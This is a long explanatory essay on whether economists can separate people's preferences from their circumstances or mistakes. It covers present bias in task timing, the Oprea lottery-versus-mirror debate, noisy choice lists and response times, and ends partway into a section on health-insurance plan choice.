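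Suppose a chore costs 10 if done on Monday and 12 if done on Tuesday. A woman with a β of 0.7 feels future costs at 70% of their full size. On the Friday before, the two costs feel like 7 and 8.4, so she plans to do the chore on Monday. On Monday, doing it immediately feels like the full 10, while Tuesday's cost still feels like 8.4, so she puts it off. Economists call this time inconsistency, because her preference changed although the chore's costs did not.

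People also differ in how well they predict their own present bias. A sophisticated person knows her β and correctly predicts what she will do. A fully naive person believes that from tomorrow she will behave as if her β were 1. A partly naive person expects some present bias but misjudges how much.

### Two colleagues and one form

Everyone in an office must submit a form today or tomorrow. The effort it takes depends on how busy the day is. People learn each morning how much effort it would take that day, and knowing today's effort doesn't help them predict tomorrow's.

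Ines has a β of 0.7, and her cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Tomorrow's cost averages 0.5, which feels like 0.35 today, so she submits today if today's cost is below 0.35, which happens 35% of the time. Tom has no present bias. His cost is 0 with probability 0.35 and otherwise 1, so it averages 0.65. He submits today only if today's cost is 0, which also happens 35% of the time. We therefore couldn't tell them apart by when they submit, however many such forms we observed.

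Now the office offers a free coffee, worth 0.1, to anyone who submits today. Ines will accept any cost below 0.45, so her figure rises to 45%. On a bad day, Tom compares 0.9 with 0.65 and still waits, so his figure stays at 35%.

A person can respond to the coffee without having present bias. Their colleague Ruth has none, and her cost is 0 with probability 0.35, 0.65 with probability 0.10, and 1 with probability 0.55. Her average cost is 0.615, so she waits when the form costs 0.65 unless she is offered the coffee. The coffee therefore moves her from 35% to 45%, exactly like Ines. The response to the coffee measures how often a person is close to her cutoff, which can happen for reasons unrelated to β.

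### Any pattern fits any degree of present bias

Heidhues and Strack proved that the problem is general. In their model, a person has a fixed number of days to finish a task and faces a known penalty if she never does. The observer cannot see her costs, but he knows the exact probability that she finishes on each day if she has not finished already. He also knows that each day's cost is drawn independently from the same distribution. Without that last assumption he could infer nothing, because he could explain any record by supposing that the task's cost on each day is zero with the same probability that she finishes on that day.

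The one firm prediction of their model is that the finishing rate among people who still have the task to do never falls as the deadline approaches. As the days run out, a person has fewer chances left of a low-cost day, so she accepts higher costs. If the office allows three days, a sophisticated Ines has a cutoff of 0.27 on the first day and 0.35 on the second, and on the third she has to submit whatever the cost. Her finishing rates are therefore 27%, 35% and 100%. The rates would also rise if her β were 1, so a rush before the deadline is not evidence of present bias.

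One of the main theorems shows that, for any record in which the finishing rates never fall and any β, δ and penalty, some distribution of costs makes a sophisticated person produce exactly that record. Another shows nearly the same for fully naive people. Neither theorem covers partly naive people.

Someone without present bias will match Ines's three-day record if the form costs her 0 with probability 0.27, 0.6 with probability 0.08, and 1 with probability 0.65 each day. On the second day she compares the cost with the third day's average of 0.698, so she submits if it is 0 or 0.6, which has a 35% chance. On the first day waiting is worth more, because the second day's cost may be low. Her cutoff is then about 0.50, so she submits only if the cost is 0, which has a 27% chance.

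The general proof for sophisticated people works the same way. It assumes the task has only a few possible payoffs, most of them exactly equal to the cutoffs for the different days. The observed finishing rates determine how likely each payoff must be, and the cutoffs then follow from a set of linear equations. A smaller β makes waiting more attractive, but a change in the spread of costs can always offset this.

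### Guessing the shape of the costs

Researchers usually tell impatience from varying costs by assuming a shape for the distribution of costs. Heidhues and Strack tested the effect of this assumption on an imaginary person whose true preferences they knew. The person had five days, no present bias, and payoffs spread evenly over a range. They gave an observer the exact finishing rates, the true δ, and the true mean and standard deviation of the payoffs, so he only had to guess the shape of the distribution and choose the β that fitted best.

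| Assumed shape | Estimated β, if the person is naive |
|---|---|
| Uniform (the truth) | 1.00 |
| Normal | 0.82 |
| Logistic | 0.76 |
| Laplace | 0.63 |
| Extreme value | 0.56 |

The extreme value shape, which economists often choose for convenience, does worst. It also underlies the formula for noisy choice in the lunch example. An observer who compared only the four wrong shapes would prefer the normal one and conclude, from an excellent fit, that the person was naive and had a β of about 0.82. Longer records did not correct the error, and in a variant where the true β was 0.9, the observer's estimates moved further from the truth as the number of days grew.

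This misspecification is awkward because it is hard to detect in the data. In another of their examples, two people have thirty days to pay a parking fine, one with a β of 1 and the other with a β of 0.8. With suitable costs, their finishing rates differ by at most 0.5% on any day.

### Other kinds of evidence

One remedy is to ask people what they would pay to have somebody else do the task, such as filing a tax return, immediately and with no trouble to them. The answer reveals a person's continuation value, which is how good or bad it feels to go on with the task undone. If she is waiting for a day when the task is less burdensome, that value should drop quickly as the deadline approaches, because she has fewer chances left, whereas it should drop more slowly if she is merely impatient.

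Heidhues and Strack show that such data do narrow the range of β, at least for a sophisticated person whose utility rises in proportion to money, but the data have to be plentiful. In their five-day example, where the true β was 1, any β between 0.82 and 1.28 remained possible even when the observer knew δ. With twenty days of data, he could estimate β tightly if he fixed δ in advance, as economists who study engine replacement also tend to do, but otherwise he could not reject a β of 0.84. Two days of data would be of little use, because the observer could not distinguish Ines from an unbiased person whose cost was 0 with probability 0.35 and 0.54 otherwise. Both would submit on the first day 35% of the time, and at the end of that day both would pay 0.35 to be rid of the form.

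Impatience and varying costs can still be hard to tell apart when a task has several deadlines in a row. Finishing rates then rise and fall repeatedly, and the proof for a single deadline no longer applies, so Heffetz, O'Donoghue and Schneider (2023), in *A Note on the Identification of Present Bias and Forgetting*, rely on numerical examples instead of a proof. Their task had deadlines on days 20, 40 and 60, with a further penalty of 20 for missing each one. For an unbiased person, the task cost nothing on 1% of days and up to about 1,500 on the rest. Lowering β to 0.8 reduced the finishing rates, but when they also cut the highest cost to about 1,100, the rates almost matched the original ones. An observer with enough data could tell the two cases apart, but only because the example restricts the distribution of costs to one simple shape, and Heffetz and colleagues doubt that any real data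 set would be large enough.

They also considered forgetting, which Heidhues and Strack had deliberately left out. A person who loses track of a task may become less likely to finish it as time passes, as long as the deadline is far away. Neither present bias nor varying costs can produce that pattern in a single person, but a mixed population can produce it even if nobody forgets, because the quick finishers drop out and leave the slow ones. Reminder letters give better evidence of forgetting, since a letter should affect only people who had forgotten. The same authors have used changes in the timing of such letters to study unpaid parking tickets in New York.

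To identify present bias, Heffetz and colleagues suggest looking for cases in which immediate and delayed costs vary separately. The office could try this with its coffee. A coffee today raises Ines's figure to 45%, but a voucher for the same coffee next week is worth only 0.07 to her now and raises it to 42%. Ruth would respond equally to both. This comparison isolates β, provided people want a coffee as much next week as they do now and some of their days fall close to the cutoff.

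In this model, a person who demands commitment, by paying to remove one of her own options or to fine herself for using it, must be time-inconsistent. But we can infer very little from the absence of such demand. Ines's average cost is 0.386 when she has two days and would be 0.50 if she had to submit today, so she would refuse an earlier deadline even if she understood her bias perfectly. Heidhues and Strack show that nobody in their model wants an earlier deadline, however strong her present bias. Perfect self-control would raise Ines's cutoff from 0.35 to 0.5 and reduce her average cost to 0.375, so she would pay at most 0.011 for it. A naive person would pay nothing, because she thinks she already has perfect self-control.

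Stated beliefs can show who is naive. If the office allows three days, it can ask Ines on the first evening how likely she is to submit the next day. A sophisticated Ines would say 35%, while a naive one would say 50% because she expects to use an unbiased person's cutoff. A small bet on the outcome would give her a reason to answer carefully. Her actual behaviour would hardly distinguish the two, since naivety lowers her chance of submitting on the first day only from 27% to 26%. Too high a prediction doesn't prove naivety, however, because an unbiased person who underestimates how busy she will be the next day would make the same error.

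### When people change their plans

Another way to look for present bias is to ask people for a plan and later let them revise it. In a 1998 experiment, Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen had participants choose a snack a week in advance. About half chose a healthy one, but only about 20% did when they were unexpectedly allowed to change their minds on the day. The obvious explanation is that many participants gave in to temptation.

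Strack and Taubinsky (2021), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, also show that people can switch from a healthy snack to an unhealthy one without being time-inconsistent. Suppose people prefer the unhealthy snack by 1 unit of utility on 80% of days, but feel bloated on the other 20% and prefer the healthy one by 5. If they don't know in advance how they will feel, the healthy snack has the higher expected utility, by 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2. They therefore choose it in advance, and switch four times out of five when the day comes. If 35% of participants are like this and the other 65% have the same tastes but already know how they will feel, then 48% choose the healthy snack in advance, 20% choose it on the day, and nobody switches from unhealthy to healthy.

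Strack and Taubinsky's theorem assumes that the observer knows exactly how often a person has each preference on the day, and that she knows the true odds when she makes her plan. It also assumes that the options lie along a line, such as how much work to leave for later, and that each person has a favourite point and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. According to the published version, even with this information the observer can reject time consistency only if she ranks some pair of options one way in advance and the opposite way every time on the day. Such complete reversals are rare.

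The size of the bias is just as uncertain. In a 2022 draft, Strack and Taubinsky imagine people who plan to split some work equally between two days but do an average of 45% of it on the first day. Even if an observer knows how steeply the cost of effort rises, his estimates of β can range from 0.15 to 8.17, depending on what he assumes about how people's circumstances vary and when people learn about them. A β above 1 would mean that people favour the future over the present. Strack and Taubinsky add that data on commitment do not solve the problem either.

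Whether this matters in practice depends on how much people's tastes vary from day to day. Strack and Taubinsky point to a food-delivery study that observed the same people revising their choices on two occasions. People's tendency to switch to unhealthier food on one occasion correlated only 0.2 to 0.33 with their tendency on the other. Stable differences between people therefore explain between 4% and 11% of the variation, and changing tastes and new information could explain much of the rest.

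Strack and Taubinsky accept that present bias exists, since they think it unlikely to be a coincidence that people mostly revise their plans towards whatever is more immediately pleasant. They also describe a design that can measure it by putting a price on each option at both dates. If a person would do an hour's work for €7 when asked a week ahead, and on average wants €10 when asked on the day, her β is 0.7. This assumes that the money arrives later in both cases and that its value to her doesn't depend on how tired or hungry she is. Those assumptions are reasonable for small sums, and several recent experiments on paid work come close to meeting them.

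### What the gym-goer wants

All of these studies try to measure how people discount the future. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate asked what an observer who already knew how people discount could learn about their rewards. Their example uses hyperbolic discounting, an older model related to the β-δ model, in which a reward t steps away gets a weight of 1/(1 + t).

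A woman can join a gym at a cost of 1, then exercise at a cost of 16, and later enjoy a benefit of 30. At home, she values the plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, more than the 0 she gets from doing nothing. Once she is at the gym, she values exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she would rather go home. A naive person joins and then leaves without exercising, while a sophisticated person foresees this and never joins. The paper adds a resolute person, who sticks to her original plan and exercises.

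All three types of person would behave exactly as before if joining were worth 15 more, because she loves a fresh start, and being at the gym were worth 30 less, whether or not she exercised. When she decides at home, the 30 counts half, so it cancels the 15. Once she is at the gym, it lowers both of her options equally, so it doesn't change which is better. But if she gave every step equal weight, joining and exercising would be worth 13 under the original rewards and −2 under the altered ones. A friend who wanted her to act in her own long-term interest therefore could not tell from her behaviour whether to send her to the gym or keep her away.

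The paper proves that the same ambiguity arises in nearly every environment with a limited number of steps, whatever the true rewards are. The only possible exception is when she and her friend give the next step the same weight relative to the present. Some methods for inferring goals, including one that uses people's routes, allow for hyperbolic discounting, but they cannot avoid this ambiguity by fitting the behaviour better.

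### Moving the deadline or adding a fine

In the lecture slides *Identifying Procrastination from the Timing of Choices*, Heidhues and Strack (2023) give policy as a reason for measuring time inconsistency. For example, if the office wants more forms on the first day, it could move the deadline or fine people who submit on the second day, with the fine payable later.

| Change | Ines submits on day one | Tom submits on day one |
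|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 35% |
| Deadline moved back to day three | 27% | 35% |
| Deadline brought forward to day one | 100% | 100% |
| Fine of 0.1 | 42% | 35% |
| Fine of 0.4 | 63% | 100% |

If the only goal is to get the forms early, an earlier deadline works under either explanation. The effect of a fine depends on the explanation: a small fine changes only Ines's behaviour, while a large one changes Tom's more. Much of that difference comes from how their costs vary and would remain even if Ines had no present bias.

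An office that cares about its staff has a reason not to bring the deadline forward, because doing so hurts both Ines and Tom, raising her average effort from 0.39 to 0.50 and his from 0.42 to 0.65. This argument against short deadlines holds for any degree of present bias, as long as costs vary independently from day to day and finishing early brings no benefit, although a naive person may overestimate how well she will use the extra time. The argument can fail for tasks such as joining a pension scheme, where the benefits start only once the person has acted.

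The best fine for Ines is about 0.21, which would move her cutoff to 0.5 and reduce her average effort by 0.011. She would pay the fine half the time, so she would be worse off unless the office returned the money. A fine of that size would not change Tom's behaviour, and he would pay it 65% of the time. Raising it above 0.35 would make him submit on the first day even when the form took an effort of 1, and his average effort would rise by more than half.

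## Lotteries valued oddly: attitude to risk or difficulty with the sum

A researcher who runs a lottery experiment sets every prize and probability, unlike an economist studying delay, who cannot see how unpleasant a tax return is on a particular evening. Even so, people's choices between lotteries directly reveal their attitude to risk only if they can work out what a lottery is worth to them. If they find that hard, an odd valuation may come from limited capacity rather than an unusual attitude to risk.

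Consider a lottery that pays $25 with 90% probability and otherwise nothing. Its expected value, the average payout over many draws, is 0.9 × $25 = $22.50. Someone who prefers $20 for certain is risk-averse, because she gives up $2.50 on average to avoid the risk. Someone who would turn down $23 to keep the lottery is risk-seeking.

In many experiments, the same people seem cautious about some lotteries and bold about others. Psychologists and economists call this the fourfold pattern.

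| | 10% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Winning $25 | Risk-seeking: people value it above $2.50 | Risk-averse: people value it below $22.50 |
| Losing $25 | Risk-averse: people would pay more than $2.50 to avoid it | Risk-seeking: people would pay less than $22.50 to avoid it |

People also tend to be loss-averse, refusing gambles that mix gains and losses, such as a coin flip to win $15 or lose $10, even when they would gain on average.

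Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, published in 1979, accounts for both. In the theory, people give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little, and losses count for more than gains of the same size. If a 10% chance gets a weight of 0.2, a 10% chance of $25 feels like $5. Many economists have treated these weights as part of what people want, while others have suspected that they describe mistakes.

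### Boxes with and without risk

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, tried to tell tastes from mistakes by taking the risk out of lotteries. Participants read a description of 100 boxes, for example 90 containing $25 and 10 containing nothing. In the lottery version, the computer opened one box at random and paid what was inside. In the riskless version, which Oprea calls a mirror, it paid the total in all the boxes divided by 100. The 90 full boxes hold $2,250, so the mirror pays $22.50 for certain.

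Oprea measured how much people valued the boxes by giving them a list of choices between the boxes and an amount of money that rose by $1 from row to row. If a woman takes the boxes in every row up to $19 and the money from $20 onwards, Oprea records a value of $19.50. She may dislike risk if the boxes are a lottery. But if they are a mirror, she has taken a certain $20 over a certain $22.50, which is a bad choice whatever her attitude to risk. Someone who values the mirror with only 10 full boxes at $6.50 makes the opposite mistake, since she turns down $6 to get $2.50.

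The tasks on loss aversion worked similarly. Half the boxes contained a loss of $10 and half a gain of $X, and participants chose between these boxes and nothing. The mirror pays (X − 10)/2, so a person who refuses it when X is 16 turns down a certain $3.

In the main version of the experiment, 184 people recruited online each valued 12 lotteries and their 12 mirrors. Some did all the lotteries first and others all the mirrors. One person in five received a bonus that depended on a randomly chosen row. In total, 673 people took part in the main version, three variations and an earlier run that had a typing error in the instructions.

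The average valuations of mirrors showed all four parts of the fourfold pattern. Oprea estimates that the pattern was 97% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and that loss aversion was 80% as strong. The median difference between a person's valuation of a lottery and of its mirror was zero in every task. People who showed the patterns strongly in mirrors also tended to show them strongly in lotteries (correlation 0.62). A pure theory of risk attitudes predicts that people will show the patterns in lotteries but not in mirrors, and only 14% of participants did so.

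Hard arithmetic does not seem to be the cause, since Oprea found much the same results when he replaced the 100 boxes with four. But changing the method of asking for valuations altered them about four times as much as removing the risk did. When he tested 113 students with stakes five times as large, the fourfold pattern became much weaker in both versions, and the mirrors resembled the lotteries less closely. The fourfold pattern was 82% as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries, and loss aversion was 54% as strong.

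Oprea concludes that much of the behaviour prospect theory describes arises because people find lotteries hard to value and take mental shortcuts. These patterns were stronger among participants who answered quickly, gave inconsistent answers, did badly on a short reasoning test or doubted their own choices.

### How a shortcut can imitate an attitude

Suppose people start from the middle of the range, $12.50, and move only 70% of the way to the correct value. They would value 10 full boxes at $5.50 and 90 full boxes at $19.50. For losses, the same shortcut gives −$5.50 and −$19.50. This shortcut produces all four parts of the pattern, although nobody in the example likes or dislikes risk.

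Careless answers can produce the same averages. Suppose 70% of people value the boxes correctly and the other 30% pick a random number between $0 and $25.

| | 10 full boxes: mean | 10 full boxes: median | 90 full boxes: mean | 90 full boxes: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct value of the mirror | $2.50 | $2.50 | $22.50 | $22.50 |
| Everybody adjusts too little | $5.50 | $5.50 | $19.50 | $19.50 |
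| 30% answer at random | $5.50 | $2.50 | $19.50 | $22.50 |

The careless group would also create a correlation between answers on lotteries and mirrors, because people who answer at random on one are likely to do so on the other. The two explanations predict different medians, and this became one of the main points of dispute about Oprea's experiment.

### Did participants understand the mirrors?

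In *Comment on Oprea's latest AER paper*, Wu (2025) announced a critique written with Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn and Robert Walatka, arguing that Oprea's design confused people. Before the tasks, participants answered questions about 50 boxes containing $16 and 50 empty ones. For example, they had to give the chance of receiving exactly $16, which is 50% for the lottery and 0% for the mirror, since the mirror always pays $8. Three quarters of participants got at least one question wrong. Among the rest, the median valuation of a mirror was at or near its expected value, while the median valuations of lotteries still followed prospect theory.

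Oprea (2025) objects in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)* that the questions were meant to teach the rules. Participants had no reason to get an answer right the first time, and they had to correct each mistake before continuing. The error rate on mirrors fell by more than half between the first question and the last. When Oprea excludes only people whose errors suggest they mistook the mirror for a lottery, the median valuation of mirrors still follows the pattern.

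He also points out that people who made more errors in training showed stronger patterns in both lotteries and mirrors. This looks more like a lack of effort than mistaking mirrors for lotteries, which cannot explain the result because it should leave valuations of lotteries unchanged.

However, carelessness is also one of the critics' explanations. On Data Colada, a blog about research methods, Simonsohn reports that 21% of Oprea's participants gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments. Among participants who made no errors in training, the rate was 12.4%, still higher than in the whole sample of any earlier experiment he compared.

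Oprea also questions the use of the median, which he regards as fragile because a small change in the data would move it away from expected value. Among people with no training errors, the mean valuation of mirrors still departs from expected value in the direction of prospect theory in every task, and these departures are highly significant. He adds that about 75% of all deviations are in that direction, and that the correlation between lottery and mirror valuations remains after people with training errors are excluded.

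None of this rules out random answers. As the table shows, a careless minority can shift the mean far without moving the median. Random answers would also tend to err in the observed direction, since 90% of the numbers between $0 and $25 are above $2.50. The medians therefore support the critics' claim that most people who understood the mirrors valued them correctly. Carelessness is a weaker explanation for the same people's lottery valuations, because the median differs from expected value as well as the mean.

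Oprea accepts that random or careless answers may drive much of his result. His critics call these answers measurement error, but he counts them among the shortcuts that mirrors can detect, and so as part of his finding. On this point, the two sides disagree mainly about whether careless answers are equally common in ordinary studies of lotteries. If they are, researchers have mistaken some of them for attitudes to risk. Simonsohn thinks Oprea's participants were too confused to represent those in other studies. Oprea responds that an experiment by Ferdinand Vieider had few incoherent answers and reached similar results.

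The critics also try subtracting each person's deviations in mirrors from her deviations in lotteries. Oprea notes that the remainder is small, which suggests that most of the pattern in lotteries is error. But the subtraction only works if deviations in mirrors are errors. Someone who mistook a mirror for a lottery would have expressed her real attitude to risk in both, and the subtraction would remove it. The remainder may also include mistakes caused by risk itself. Oprea cites Martínez-Marquina and colleagues (2019), who found that people made more mistakes in a bidding task when it involved risk than in an equivalent task without it.

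### Whether a mistake can be a preference

*Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality* (Wakker, 2025) accepts that riskless tasks can produce these patterns but denies that this counts against prospect theory. Kahneman and Tversky never claimed that the patterns were rational, and wrote in 1979 that such departures must lead to "normatively unacceptable consequences". They did not confine the patterns to risk either, since they based the theory partly on how people perceive brightness, loudness and temperature. Wakker thinks complexity helps to explain the patterns, but that they can still be preferences about risk even if other preferences have the same causes.

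Part of this disagreement is about the word "preference". Oprea uses it only for a ranking that reflects a person's welfare, as he explains in a footnote, whereas economists often use it for whatever people choose. He says his results favour one long-standing interpretation of prospect theory, that it describes shortcuts, over another, that it describes tastes. He and Wakker therefore agree on much of the substance.

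Oprea would leave the patterns out of calculations of people's welfare, whereas Wakker would use prospect theory to estimate the distortions and remove them, so that an adviser could recover what a person really wants. Both proposals need a normative assumption about which part of a choice is the error.

### Later experiments

The list of choices itself may cause the odd valuations. In *New Comment on Oprea (2024)*, Sohn and a co-author (2025) report that 55% of participants valued 90 boxes of $25 below 10 boxes of $25. This is so far above Simonsohn's 21% that the two counts must differ in their definitions or their participants. In Sohn's analysis, people who made this mistake produced most of the oddities in how mirrors were valued, largely by choosing at random, and the others valued mirrors much closer to their expected values. Oprea had already noted that valuations depend heavily on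 how people are asked for them, but he took this as evidence that people rely on shallow shortcuts.

A single choice between two options avoids much of this difficulty. If people have to choose between $2.50 for certain and a 10% chance of $25, random answers push the results towards an even split, so they cannot create a majority for the lottery. In an experiment of this kind by Wu, according to Data Colada, people took more risks with unlikely gains than with likely ones when they faced lotteries, but not when they faced mirrors. But only about half of them chose the lottery with a 10% chance, fewer than prospect theory would suggest. Oprea cites an experiment by Vieider in which people made nearly the same choices between mirrors as between lotteries, so the evidence from simple choices conflicts.

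*When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these studies, covers several experiments with more than 4,000 participants and 74,000 decisions. In the main experiment, 999 people chose between a certain amount and a chance of winning $30. The certain amount was $1 above the lottery's expected value in about half the tasks and $1 below it in the rest. In the riskless tasks, people chose between two certain payments, at least one of which appeared as a formula they had to work out.

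In the risky tasks, people who had to describe the options before choosing took the certain amount 74% of the time. Someone who cared only about expected value would have taken it 50% of the time. Because the tasks were balanced, random slips would not have changed that 50%, so the 74% is good evidence of something other than noise.

Bernheim and colleagues also studied the common ratio effect. When they divided the chances of winning in both options by five, people chose the safer one 15 percentage points less often. Expected utility theory predicts no change, because both chances fall in the same proportion.

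Participants also filled in a table for each option, listing the possible payments and their chances, so the researchers could tell who had recognised a riskless task as riskless. When participants were not confused, or when the display emphasised that there was no risk, both patterns became much weaker in the riskless tasks but remained strong in the risky ones. In further analyses, the researchers traced the remaining patterns in the riskless tasks to causes that do not imply mistakes in the risky ones.

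This supports the critics but doesn't test Oprea's claims directly, because Bernheim and colleagues studied neither the full fourfold pattern nor loss aversion. They also found that many people who correctly filled in the table for a riskless task still chose the smaller payment, so passing a comprehension test doesn't show that someone has chosen well.

Bernheim and colleagues' results also weaken one of Oprea's supporting arguments, that people who doubted their choices showed stronger patterns. When asked why they lacked confidence, many participants said they were unsure whether the gamble would turn out well, or that they liked the two options about equally, and neither answer implies a mistake.

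### When slips look like caution

Random slips can distort estimates of risk attitudes even if everyone understands the task. Ola Andersson, Håkan Holm, Jean-Robert Tyran and Erik Wengström showed this in *Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability: Preferences or Noise?* (2016). Earlier studies had found that people with lower cognitive ability were more risk-averse. Andersson and his colleagues suspected that these people might simply make more slips, and that the choice lists in those studies made slips look like caution.

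A woman who cares only about expected value can choose between a certain amount of money and a lottery with a 50% chance of €10. She should choose the lottery when the certain amount is below €5 and the certain amount when it is higher. One list pairs the lottery with €1, €2, €3, €4 and €6, so she should make one safe choice. Another pairs it with €4, €6, €7, €8 and €9, so she should make four. Now suppose she sometimes ticks the wrong option.

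| Chance of a slip in each row | Average safe choices, low list | Average safe choices, high list |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 10% | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| 30% | 1.9 | 3.1 |

Most of her slips on the low list add a safe choice, and most on the high list remove one. A researcher who ignored the slips would conclude that she was risk-averse on the low list and risk-seeking on the high list, although her attitude to risk is the same on both.

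Andersson and his colleagues gave lists with opposite biases to a large sample of the Danish population. People with lower cognitive ability seemed more risk-averse than others on one kind of list and less risk-averse on the other. The researchers concluded that cognitive ability is related to random decision-making, not to attitudes to risk.

The same reasoning applies to Oprea's finding that people who did badly on a reasoning test showed stronger patterns. In his lists, the correct value is near the bottom for 10 full boxes and near the top for 90, so more slips would strengthen the fourfold pattern whatever people's attitude to risk.

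### What response times add

Balanced lists reduce this bias, but they don't settle which option someone prefers when her choices vary. Suppose a woman chooses a certain payment over a lottery 60% of the time. The noisy-choice formula from the lunch example implies that she values the payment more on average, because it assumes that her valuations vary symmetrically around their average. Without that assumption, she might prefer the payment by 1 unit of utility on 60% of occasions and the lottery by 3 units on the other 40%. The lottery would then be better for her on average, by 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 units.

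Carlos Alós-Ferrer, Ernst Fehr and Nick Netzer showed in *Time Will Tell* (2021) how response times can help. They assume that people decide faster when the difference in value feels larger. An observer can then count how often a person has chosen each option within one second, within two seconds, and so on. If the person has chosen the payment at least as often as the lottery at every time limit, and more often at some, she values the payment more on average, whatever the shape of the noise.

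To see why, let v be the momentary advantage of the payment, which is negative when the lottery seems better. Its average is

E[v] = ∫₀^∞ [P(v > z) − P(v < −z)] dz.

Each value of z corresponds to a time limit, because a difference larger than z produces a decision in less than a certain time. If the payment is not behind at any time limit, the expression in brackets is never negative, so the average isn't negative either. The observer doesn't need to know how many seconds correspond to a given difference in value.

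The test doesn't always give an answer. In the example with differences of 1 and 3, the woman chooses the lottery quickly and the payment slowly. She chooses the lottery more often at short time limits but the payment more often overall, so the test is inconclusive. With stronger assumptions about the noise, Alós-Ferrer and his colleagues can also use response times to predict choices the observer has not seen.

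Response times would help less with the dispute over mirrors, because they can show which option somebody values more on average but not whether that valuation is a mistake. A person who quickly picks a number near the middle of a list will look as decisive as someone with a strong preference. Oprea found that fast participants showed stronger patterns, and he took their speed as a sign of low effort.

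### Identifiable but hard to estimate

Choices between lotteries can also help separate what people want from what they believe. Suppose a woman is indifferent between €4 for certain and €10 if it rains tomorrow. She may think the chance of rain is 40% and care only about expected value, or she may think it is 50% and dislike risk, so that €4 is half as good to her as €10. An observer can tell these explanations apart by offering her €10 on a coin flip, since this fixes her belief at 50%. In the first case she would prefer the coin flip to €4, and in the second she would still be indifferent.

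If her choices are noisy, the observer also needs to see many of them. With the utility of €10 set to 1 and her precision to 5, she would choose the coin flip 62% of the time in the first case and 50% in the second. After 20 choices, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points, too wide to tell the two cases apart. It takes almost 70 choices to reduce the margin to 12 points, the difference between the cases.

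*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* studies this problem by simulating people who choose under uncertainty and whose beliefs, utilities and precision, which it calls sensitivity, are unknown. When these people face only events whose probabilities they must judge for themselves, their beliefs and utilities are hard to infer from their choices, because a change in one can largely offset a change in the other. Adding lotteries with stated probabilities makes the utilities identifiable in principle. But when the total number of choices stays the same, the lotteries narrow the margin of error for utilities by less than 1%.

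By contrast, once a convention has fixed the scale of utility, the method estimates precision well from either kind of choice, and its accuracy depends on the number of choices, not their type. These results hold for one design and one set of starting assumptions. Lotteries chosen specifically to reveal utilities might do better, a possibility the paper leaves to later work.

Sample size is also a problem in the dispute over mirrors. Restricting Oprea's data to people who made no training errors removes three quarters of the sample, so the argument about medians depends on the remaining quarter.

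### Would clearer presentation change the choices?

The two main accounts share some predictions and differ on others. The first column below shows what we would expect if odd valuations of lotteries reflect attitudes to risk, and people value mirrors similarly only because they misunderstand them. The second shows what we would expect if people use shortcuts to value both.

| Change | Attitudes to risk | Shortcuts |
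|---|---|---|
| Print the expected value beside each mirror | People value mirrors correctly | People value mirrors correctly |
| Print the expected value beside each lottery | No change | Little change |
| Make it obvious that mirrors carry no risk, but leave people to work out the value | People value mirrors almost correctly | Mirrors still show the patterns |
| Give people practice with lotteries | No change, unless practice alters their tastes | The patterns weaken |

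Printing a lottery's expected value doesn't reveal whether people value it oddly because of their attitude to risk or because they have difficulty with the sum. Oprea explains that somebody who knows the expected value still has to work out how much she minds the risk, so she may go on using a shortcut. He cites several studies in which giving people the expected value had little effect on their valuations. A researcher who only wants to predict the effect of printing it therefore doesn't need to settle why people value lotteries as they do.

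The last two changes distinguish the two accounts, but the evidence is divided. Bernheim and colleagues found that emphasising the absence of risk removed most of the resemblance between behaviour in risky and riskless tasks, as the first account predicts. Oprea cites experiments in which probability weighting and related oddities faded with experience, as the second predicts. Both accounts could be right if people dislike risk and also value lotteries carelessly, with the mix varying by task.

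An adviser needs to know whether a client's valuation reflects her attitude to risk or difficulty with the sum. Suppose she holds the lottery with a 90% chance of $25, values it at $19.50, and has an offer of $20 for it. If she dislikes the risk that much, she should sell. If she arrived at $19.50 by starting from the middle of the range and adjusting too little, and the risk does not bother her, selling would cost her $2.50 on average.

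## Insurance plans not chosen: disliked, misunderstood or unnoticed

A health plan is a lottery too, because its cost to a family depends on who falls ill, but nobody tells the family the odds. To choose well, an employee has to find out what each plan covers, estimate her family's medical bills, and get round to choosing. If she stays in an expensive plan, she may dislike risk, but she may also have misunderstood the alternative or never looked at it.

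Handel and Kolstad (2015), in *Health Insurance for "Humans"*, tried to separate these explanations by combining records of employees' choices at a large American company with a survey of what those employees knew. An earlier working paper with the same title (Handel and Kolstad, 2013) describes the company's plans and the estimates in detail.

### Two plans with the same doctors

Nearly all of the company's roughly 55,000 employees chose between two plans, which covered the same doctors and treatments. The low-deductible plan paid all bills from doctors in its network. In the high-deductible plan, a family paid the first $3,750 of each year's bills itself (the deductible) and then 10% of further bills, until it had paid $6,250 in total. In return, the company put $3,750 into a tax-free savings account that the family could spend on medical care.

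A family with no medical bills was therefore $3,750 better off in the high-deductible plan, and a family with very large bills was $2,500 worse off. The two plans cost the same if the bills came to $3,750. Families could also save tax by adding up to $2,500 of their own money to the account. A family that added half of this and paid tax at 35% would save about $440, which raises the break-even point to about $8,100.

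Handel and Kolstad calculate from actual 2011 bills that 60% of employees would have been better off in the high-deductible plan if they had contributed half the permitted amount, and 35% if they had contributed nothing. Only 11% of employees were in the plan that year, and 17% the year after.

### How ignorance can look like caution

The standard economic model assumes that employees know the odds of different medical bills and understand both plans, so only their attitude to risk can explain why they turn down a plan that would save them money on average. Handel and Kolstad use the utility function

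u(x) = −(1/γ)·exp(−γx),

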